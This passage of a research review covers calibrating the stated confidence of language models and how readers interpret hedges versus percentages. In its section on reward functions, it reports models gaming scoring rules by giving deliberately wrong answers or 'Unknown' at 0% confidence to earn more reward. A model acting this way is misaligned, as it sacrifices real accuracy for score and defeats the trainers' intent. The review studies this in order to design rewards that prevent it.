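*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) kept the answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. It used the logarithmic score and capped the extremes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, with no loss of accuracy. On medical exam questions the model hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, ECE hardly changed (0.282 to 0.293), though AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. Each training run took seven days on one GPU.

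Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together, with the reward

$$R = y - (p-y)^2.$$

The first term matters because a model that controls its answer can cheat a scoring rule. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. With the extra point for being right, a calibrated model expects

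$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. The logarithmic score doesn't work in the same way, because its penalties can outweigh the point for being right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed. The third column below gives the expected reward for an honest, calibrated answer with a 40% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0 under all these rewards, so a negative value means that cheating earns more than answering honestly.

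| Reward | Expected reward if calibrated | At 40% | Accuracy: easy questions | Accuracy: hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 0.40 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | $-p(1-p)$ | −0.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | $p^2$ | 0.16 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | $2p^2 - p$ | −0.08 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | −0.27 | 20.2% | 2.0% |

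With the last two rewards, cheating increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50% and about 65% respectively, which fits the larger relative losses on hard questions. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With the safe reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to be well calibrated with little loss of accuracy. On their altered version of HotpotQA, ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while their reward gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the ECE was 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with their reward, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model.

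The model had learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating the number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Discussing doubts in words seems to improve the calibration of the stated number, even when training rewards only the number.

The method doesn't always work. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, and after 437 training steps the model's average confidence was still above 90%, although its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 80%. They had tuned the runs only lightly. This may also be because the model seldom wrote low numbers, and reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. *ConfTuner*'s loss adjusts the probability of every confidence level on every example, and it lowered the same model's confidence.

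More recent work changes what the reward covers. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the Brier-based reward. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewards the model for stating a number close to the share of right answers in a group of samples. The target is again an estimate, but it takes little extra computation because training already samples a group of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward to train models to reason about a distribution of answers.

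### The same reward for hedges

A scoring rule works on numbers, so using one to reward hedges such as "likely" requires a numerical value for each hedge. The value can come from a phrase table or from a judge that reads the whole sentence.

With a phrase table, the mathematics barely changes. If $v_k$ is the value of phrase $k$, the loss is

$$\sum_k q_k\,(y - v_k)^2.$$

If an answer has a 67% chance of being correct, writing "likely", which has a survey median of 70%, raises the expected loss by only 0.0009 compared with stating 67%. Writing "about even" raises it by 0.029, so the model should learn to write "likely". The single-token version of the loss wouldn't cover phrases such as "highly likely", but reinforcement learning could.

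The table has to stay fixed during training, because refitting it would let the model label answers that are usually right as "unlikely" without losing any reward.

Yeh and colleagues' list gives each hedge a beta distribution. Averaging the squared error over that distribution would add the phrase's variance to its penalty. If "maybe" is $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$, its variance is 0.05. For an answer with an even chance of being right, "maybe" would then have a higher expected penalty than any phrase assigned a single value between 28% and 72%. Using only the mean of each distribution avoids this.

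A judge could score free wording such as "I'd guess". Tao and colleagues' mapper was built to measure hedges, but it is probably fast enough to use during training. Its typical error of 7 points would add only about 0.005 to the average squared error. Consistent errors would do more harm. If the judge assigns 67% to a phrase that people take to mean 80%, the model gets the best possible reward for using that phrase when its answers are right 67% of the time, and people will trust those answers too much.

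## How many confidence levels models and forecasters use

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 confidence levels, but a model that only writes 90, 95 or 100 uses three of them. A model that fully used nine hedging phrases could tell readers more. The value of a finer scale therefore depends on how many levels a speaker uses and whether the differences between them are meaningful.

### Clustering on round numbers

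Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, counted the levels that six models use when someone simply asks for a number. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each prompt asked for an answer and a whole number between two bounds, where the lower bound meant no confidence and the upper one absolute certainty. These are the results for the usual 0–100 scale, averaged over the three question sets:

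| Model | Commonest value (share of answers) | Share of three commonest values | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 |

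Depending on the model, 89% to 97% of the stated confidence levels were multiples of five, and the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's levels covered only about 12 points of the scale. Some clustering would be correct on easy questions, since a model that gets everything right should say 100 every time. But Gemini was right on only 79% of the questions where it stated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those where it stated 95.

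Smaller models' stated confidence clusters even more. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven of these models 524 trivia questions, and on average 91.7% of their answers had a confidence of 95 or above. Cacioli also tested ten phrases for stating confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With these, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the new instructions interfered with answering, so the test provides little evidence about whether phrases would spread confidence out.

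Dai and Wang used unusual ranges to test whether models adapt to the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, about 20% of a model's answers would be multiples of five if it spread them evenly, but the actual share was 77% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers fell well outside the range, depending on the model. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered little more than one point.

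Dai and Wang attribute this to how often certain numbers appear in pre-training text. That is plausible, although they didn't examine any training data.

### Entropy as a count of used levels

A count of distinct values exaggerates how many levels a model uses, because a value that turns up once in a thousand answers counts as much as one that turns up in half of them. Entropy takes frequency into account. If a model states level $k$ in a share $p_k$ of its answers, the entropy in bits is

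$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

If $n$ levels are used equally often, their entropy $H$ is $\log_2 n$ bits, so $2^H$ converts any entropy into an equivalent number of evenly used levels. An even split between two values has an entropy of 1 bit, equivalent to two levels. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, equivalent to about 1.4 levels.

The six models' entropies range from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, equivalent to using about two to four confidence levels equally often. Nine phrases used equally often would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, and 101 percentages used equally often would have 6.66 bits.

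The published entropies seem too low for the shares in the same table, though. Gemini gave one value 68.4% of the time and two others 23.7% of the time between them. Those shares imply an entropy of at least 1.37 bits, or 2.6 levels. Maverick's imply at least 2.0 bits, or four levels. Even if Maverick spread the rest of its answers as evenly as possible over its 25 less common values, it would reach only about eight levels, so its answers on the 101-point scale would still carry less information than nine evenly used phrases could.

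Entropy measures how varied a model's stated confidence levels are, not how informative they are. A model that chose between 40% and 90% by coin flip would have one bit of entropy, but its stated confidence would be unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

### Why the 0–20 scale scored best

Dai and Wang also tried scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50, and added Llama 3 8B as a seventh model. They rescaled every stated value to lie between 0 and 1, chose a threshold, and counted anything above it as high confidence. Let $h$ be the share of correct answers with high confidence and $f$ the share of wrong ones. Their measure of how well confidence tracks correctness is

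$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is zero if right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often. If 75% of right answers do, a meta-$d'$ of 1.84 means that about 12% of wrong ones do as well.

The related M-ratio divides meta-$d'$ by $d'$, a psychology measure of how well someone performs the task itself. This is supposed to make scores on easy and hard tasks comparable.

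| Scale | GPT-5.2: meta-d′ | GPT-5.2: M-ratio | Maverick: meta-d′ | Maverick: M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 0–10 | 1.75 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| 0–20 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 0–50 | 1.80 | 0.91 | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.82 |

All seven models scored best on 0–20 and worst on 0–5, on both measures. The gain from replacing 0–100 with 0–20 was small. If GPT-5.2 kept giving high confidence to 75% of its right answers, the rise in its score from 1.84 to 1.92 would cut the share of wrong answers with high confidence from about 12% to 11%. The 0–20 scale kept its lead when Dai and Wang reworded GPT-5.2's prompt and when they made GPT-5.2 and Maverick sample their answers more randomly.

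The low scores for the coarse scales may come from the thresholds. Dai and Wang counted confidence as high only if it was strictly above the threshold, which they set at 0.9 and 0.95. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top number passes, so 9 out of 10 is treated the same as 0. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer, because 19 on the first and 95 on the second both rescale to 0.95.

Thresholds also complicate the results for shifted scales. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 when the scale ran from 60 to 100. If a model keeps writing 95 on that scale, its rescaled confidence is 0.875, which is below both thresholds. Some of the fall could therefore occur even if the model's numbers ranked its answers just as well as before.

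AUROC needs no threshold, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100. They give ECE for each scale, and it was lowest on 0–20 for all six main models (0.05 against 0.08 on 0–100 for GPT-5.2, and 0.08 against 0.11 for Maverick). Most of that difference seems to come from how answers are grouped into bins. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the gap on MMLU was 0.003 for both GPT-5.2 (0.048 on 0–20 against 0.051 on 0–100) and Maverick (0.075 against 0.078).

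M-ratio also has limitations. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, reports that the standard version of meta-$d'$ fits the results at every threshold together, and that most measures of this kind apply only to tasks with two choices. MMLU has four options per question and GSM8K has none. Earlier studies that Rahnev reviews found that meta-$d'$ and M-ratio shift when people tend towards high or low confidence in general, although Rahnev's own tests found only a weak effect. Changing the scale could easily produce such a tendency.

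M-ratio can also change because its denominator does. Maverick's M-ratio rose by about 9% between 0–100 and 0–20, while its meta-$d'$ rose by only 5% and its accuracy hardly changed. Cacioli (2026) reports larger changes in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, which ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 questions twice, changing only how precisely the model's weights were stored. Arts and literature went from the lowest M-ratio of four subjects (0.61) to the highest (1.54), while the subjects' order on AUROC stayed the same. The experiment tested only one model and used token probabilities rather than stated confidence, but it is a good argument for reporting AUROC as well.

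The scale experiment is more convincing evidence that clustering is a habit. Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five percentage points, so its 21 levels match the multiples of five from 0 to 100, which already made up 94% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–100 scale. The shorter scale therefore offered almost no new levels, yet GPT-5.2's entropy on MMLU rose from 1.48 bits to 2.85 (from about three levels to seven), and Maverick's rose from 1.95 to 3.02 (from about four levels to eight). The exact increases are uncertain because of the doubts about the published entropies, but GPT-5.2 also wrote far fewer multiples of five on the 0–20 scale (61% of answers).

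The models received no training between the two conditions, so a model that uses only three percentages may be able to tell more than three levels of confidence apart.

### What rounding costs human forecasters

People also round their forecasts, but less than models do. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. About 49% of the forecasts were multiples of 10, and another 25% were other multiples of 5. The remaining quarter were not multiples of 5, compared with 4% to 11% of the answers from Dai and Wang's models.

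To test whether the extra detail made the forecasts more accurate, Friedman and colleagues sorted them into categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. They used two categories to represent phrases such as "we assess", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official vocabularies of US intelligence. One seven-level vocabulary divides the scale equally, while the other, from 2015, has narrow categories at the ends for chances of up to 5% and of 95% or more.

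The table shows how much Brier scores worsened on average across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Levels after rounding | Everyone | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (2015) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
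| Three | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding to seven levels makes most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lost much more accuracy, partly because their errors were already so small, with a median Brier score of 0.032. If an event has a 1% chance, rounding a correct forecast up to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, adds almost 0.004 to the expected score. That is 12% of 0.032, and more than twice the average increase of $w^2/12$ for forecasts spread evenly over a category. The 2015 vocabulary also has seven levels, but its narrow end categories avoid most of this loss. A trainer who chooses seven hedges for a strong model should therefore place several near the top of the scale, where most of the model's answers belong.

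Rounding sometimes improved forecasters' scores. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts (below about 14% or above 86%) to the midpoints of the equal categories, the median Brier score improved by 0.5%, probably because many of those forecasts were overconfident. Rounding could also help an overconfident model. The answers Gemini gave with a confidence of 100 were right 79% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Counting them as 93%, the midpoint of the highest of seven equal levels, would improve the score to about 0.19.

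The researchers also estimated how many levels each person could use, by finding the smallest number at which rounding did no statistically detectable harm. The average superforecaster could use about 11. An hour of training in probability and more practice both went with a higher number, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. (The effect of practice may be partly statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in someone who has made more forecasts.)

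The forecasters all gave numbers. Rounding those numbers afterwards shows how much accuracy is lost with fewer levels if every reader takes each phrase to mean the exact midpoint of its range, which is a best case for words.

### Whether training spreads the values out

In theory, training should let a model use as many confidence levels as it can tell apart. Tan and colleagues prove that suitable rewards, like *ConfTuner*'s loss, favour a permitted value next to the true chance of being right, whether or not that value is a round number. But a longer list of values helps only if the model can make the finer distinctions, and *ConfTuner* gained only slightly from training Llama on a 0–100 scale instead of 0–9.

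The confidence values a fine-tuned model states may reflect its training labels. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and set each question's confidence target between 5% and 95% according to how many answers were right. There were 11 possible targets, but on 85% of the questions Gemma got all ten answers right or all ten wrong, so the target was 95% or 5%. Before training, nearly 98% of its stated values were at the top of the scale. After training, it stated 5% confidence on 494 of 1,000 new questions and 95% on 498.

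Two confidence levels, 5% and 95%, were enough to raise AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774, but they were badly calibrated. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

This was the second attempt. In the first, which Cacioli had registered in advance, the training data left out questions on which Gemma's most common answer was wrong. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. The successful version needs replication because it wasn't registered in advance, but the difference between the two results fits the idea that a model can't learn to state confidence levels that its training data rarely contain.

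OLMo 2's hedges fit the same pattern. Eikema and colleagues trained it on a wider mix of targets, and the shares they published for its nine phrases give an entropy of 2.6 bits when the hedges are inside the sentence and 2.8 bits when they follow it. That is equivalent to using six or seven levels evenly, more than most of Dai and Wang's models can have used on a 0–100 scale. The difference can't be attributed to words alone, because OLMo 2 had confidence training and its questions were often obscure, which gave it more reason to express doubt.

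Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, directly reward models for using a variety of confidence levels. They argue that rewards based on one answer at a time push confidence towards 0 and 1 in practice, and that models also fall back on values such as 0.8 and 0.9. When many answers share the same value, a developer can't use it to pick out the safest ones. Suppose a model writes 0.95 on 300 answers and 8% of them are wrong. A developer who tolerates 5% errors can't accept the group, even if 150 of the answers are nearly all right. If the model had written 0.97 on those 150 and 0.93 on the rest, the developer could have kept the 150.

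Their method, CARE, looks at a whole batch of answers and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen tolerance. It rewards correct answers for being above the cut-off and wrong ones for being below it, and repeats this for several tolerances. Two smaller rewards encourage variety. For the first, the trainer divides the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ equal bins and pays

$$\max(-1,\ 1 - Bm),$$

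where $m$ is the share of the batch in the same bin as the answer. With ten bins, a confidence value earns 0.5 if its bin holds 5% of the batch and −1 if it holds 20% or more. The second pays $1 - 2s$, where $s$ is the share of the batch with almost exactly the same value.

After a model was trained on mathematics, a user could accept 42.4% of its answers at a 5% error rate, compared with 0.8% with Damani and colleagues' reward. After training on HotpotQA, the share was 23.6% on unfamiliar question sets, compared with 12.3%. These figures combine all the rewards. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that more varied values help at low error rates, but most of the improvement could come from the cut-offs.

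The variety rewards also favor differences in stated confidence that don't reflect differences in the chance of being right. If every answer in a batch had a 90% chance of being right, a model would get a higher variety reward by writing 0.2 on some of them. The cut-off reward discourages this, but a developer who needs calibrated percentages as well as a good ranking would have to check that it is strong enough.

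## How people read and act on words and numbers

A finer confidence scale helps users only if they notice the differences and act on them. Experiments have measured which format people prefer, what probability they infer, whether they rely on the answer, and whether they make better decisions. A format that does well on one of these measures doesn't always do well on the others. For example, someone might prefer percentages and read "30%" correctly, but still accept the answer because the explanation sounds good.

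### What readers prefer

People tend to want probabilities from others as numbers but give their own in words, which Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, call the preference paradox. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review later research and find that the preference for giving words depends on the situation. Doctors are less keen on words when a drug's side effects are severe, and people use words more for uncertainty that comes from gaps in their own knowledge than for chance events. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* questions whether the preference is as general as earlier work claimed. Most people want to receive numbers, or numbers with words, especially when a decision matters.

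Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a medical chat. The mock-ups expressed confidence with "high" or "low" labels, percentages (85% or 30%), or wording such as "reliable sources agree". Most of the eight preferred percentages because they seemed exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from. "High confidence" was often enough for simple questions.

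Eight young people can't establish what users in general want. But the researchers also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. Tao and colleagues similarly argue in favour of hedges because people don't normally ask for a confidence score with their questions. Most people will therefore see whatever format the developer makes the default.

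Preferences also look different when people compare whole answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets of chosen and rejected answers that developers had used to train a reward model, which scores text during preference tuning. Hedges appeared slightly more often in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%), but the reward model scored hedged answers far lower than plain ones. On questions about capital cities, its average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") and −1.86 for hedged ones. Preference tuning could therefore remove hedges even if users say they want to know when a model is unsure. The paper didn't test percentages, which raters may dislike too.

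### What probability readers infer

Readers tend to misjudge words most at the ends of the scale. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a test of the IPCC's probability phrases with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. One randomly chosen group saw the phrases alone, and the other also saw the official range in brackets, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)" (Verma, Howgego and Padma). According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" on its own as around 70%. For the most extreme phrases, adding the numbers doubled the share of readings that fell within the official range.

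The same happens in medicine. In one study that Dhami and Mandel describe, people who saw only words overestimated a 2% chance of side effects and underestimated an 85% chance, compared with people who saw words and numbers together. Readers may likewise trust a chatbot's answers too little when it calls them "very likely" and too much when it calls them "very unlikely".

Numbers solve this problem, but people can disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Writing "85% chance that this answer is right" would presumably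 help. A hedge inside a sentence is less ambiguous in this way, since the "probably" in "it's probably Canberra" clearly refers to the chance that the answer is Canberra.

Numbers are less ambiguous than words about the size of a chance, but a bare percentage can be more ambiguous about what the chance refers to.

It is less clear whether words are more intuitive. People find words easier and more natural to produce, according to Dhami and Mandel, but this helps the speaker, and a model doesn't need that help. Readers have more trouble with words than with numbers when they have to combine them. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 people, on averaging and multiplying probabilities. People were less accurate and less consistent with words, and more of them said they had guessed.

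Suppose an answer depends on two independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49,$$

but someone who reads "likely" twice has no obvious route to "about even". Dhami and Mandel also report that people tend to average two numerical forecasts but count verbal ones, so that two forecasts of "likely" add up to something more than likely. A user who puts the same question to two chatbots could easily make that mistake, particularly if both learned from the same wrong source.

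Some evidence favours words. In *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992) had 60 people choose between lotteries and also bid for them, using chances that six analysts had estimated in both words and numbers. People often choose one lottery but bid more for the other, which is inconsistent. The participants did this significantly less often with verbal estimates than with numerical ones. More consistent choices aren't necessarily better, but the result is a reason to doubt that numbers always lead to clearer thinking.

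Words can also suggest what to do. In research that Dhami and Mandel cite, people saw clearer implicit recommendations in verbal probabilities than in numbers. "I'm not sure, but" suggests checking the answer, while a reader given "55%" has to work out whether to check. But a phrase can push people the wrong way. In another study in their review, people were more willing to recommend a treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working, even though they took that phrase to mean a lower probability than the negative phrase.

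*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice between "unlikely" and "a small probability". According to a news report on the research, *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 UK residents and found that some of the IPCC's wording made scientists seem divided and their predictions extreme. A reader could likewise take a chatbot's "unlikely" as a sign that experts disagree when it only reflects a weak guess by the model.

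### From the model's confidence to the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence readers pick up from its prose alone. They showed 122 Americans answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly trusted the models too much.

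The researchers then showed another 179 people explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in wording clearly raised readers' estimates. Longer explanations raised them too, but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the hedge and the answer. The rest of a long, fluent answer can therefore counteract a hedge at its start. It could probably counteract a percentage too, but no participant saw one.

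Each question appeared with all three hedges, so the wording did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for trainers, but it is a simulation. People who used a consistently honest model might learn to rely on its hedges more, which the readers in this study had no chance to do.

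### Trust in a number and trust in an answer

Many organisations worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. For unemployment, a third of the versions gave only the estimate of 1,484,000, another third added a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest instead added that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The scores below are averages over all three topics, with trust scored out of 7.

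| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, verbal statements lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and ranges lowered it by 0.15. A later study of COVID statistics, with over 10,000 people in 12 countries, had similar results. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that ranges slightly lowered trust in the statistics but not in their source, while vague wording lowered trust in both.

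Two things limit what this result implies about hedges. The verbal statement gave no idea of how far off the figure might be, so its vagueness may have caused the negative effect. Readers of the ranges also made little use of their precision. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range didn't significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers noticed the range but, without context, apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide.

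Warren and colleagues found that initial trust in a chatbot's answer was lowest when the answer came with a percentage. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The answer came with a "high" or "low" label, a more prominent version of the same label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra. Initial trust was significantly higher with ordinary labels and with source icons than with percentages, but only by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, respectively.

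This doesn't contradict the research on statistics, because a range around an unemployment figure implies the figure is roughly right, while "30%" under an answer means the answer is probably wrong. The trust scores also combine the high-confidence and low-confidence versions. If percentages scored lower because readers took "30%" more seriously than "low confidence", that would count in favour of percentages.

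However, the results show no sign of that. Across all the formats that showed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, and this gap didn't differ significantly between formats. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence.

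The experiment is unusually relevant because it uses both percentages and words to show confidence in the same answers, but it isn't quite a test of hedges. "Low confidence" is a label under an answer, not part of a sentence. The version with confidence wording also had source icons, and some of its wording was about the sources, such as a warning that few of them listed the same instructions. Participants also never had to use the answers.

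### Whether readers rely on the answer

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance more directly, though with only 25 participants. Participants saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. Nearly 90% relied on replies with emphatic phrases, and about 90% chose to look up the answer after a clear hedge. Participants were split on phrases between the two.

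Close to 90% of people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is", about as many as relied on emphatic ones. Most people will therefore treat an answer as confident if the model leaves out its confidence. This makes the choice between words and numbers less important than whether the model states its confidence at all.

Those participants had only the wording to go on. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people saw full answers with links and could search the web, and they agreed with hedged answers only 6 to 14 percentage points less often than with unhedged ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people also saw the whole answer, and stated confidence had very little effect. The three tasks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but stated confidence seems to matter less when readers have other things to judge by.

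### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that they were unlikely to know the answers to. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of the answers shown to one of these groups had a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and half of those shown to another had an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

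| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and willingness to use the AI, and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the AI, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better.

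Comparing answers within each group suggests a different reading. Impersonal hedges significantly lowered agreement with the hedged answers, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges lowered it less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and that drop was not significant. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges.

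First-person hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones may have made them warier of particular answers. Participants' explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. The comparison of wrong answers was exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

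If this holds up, a trainer might choose differently depending on the model. Wariness about all of a model's answers is useful when the model is often wrong and poor at identifying its errors. If a model's hedges are well calibrated, readers should doubt only the hedged answers. Two of OpenAI's sample phrases, "I'm not sure" and "I think", are in the first person.

First-person wording can also make a claim more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research in which "I feel like" persuaded people more than "It feels like". They suggest that the first person gets readers more involved, which strengthens a warning but could also strengthen an unjustified "I'm certain".

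### Whether readers decide better

People don't always decide better when they know how reliable an answer is. Steyvers and colleagues also had the multiple-choice participants give their own answers. Hedges that matched the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of the model but not the accuracy of their answers. The participants had little expertise and no other source of help, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

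In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants could search the web, and first-person hedges raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped because they prompted extra checking, which is useful when half of the answers are wrong.

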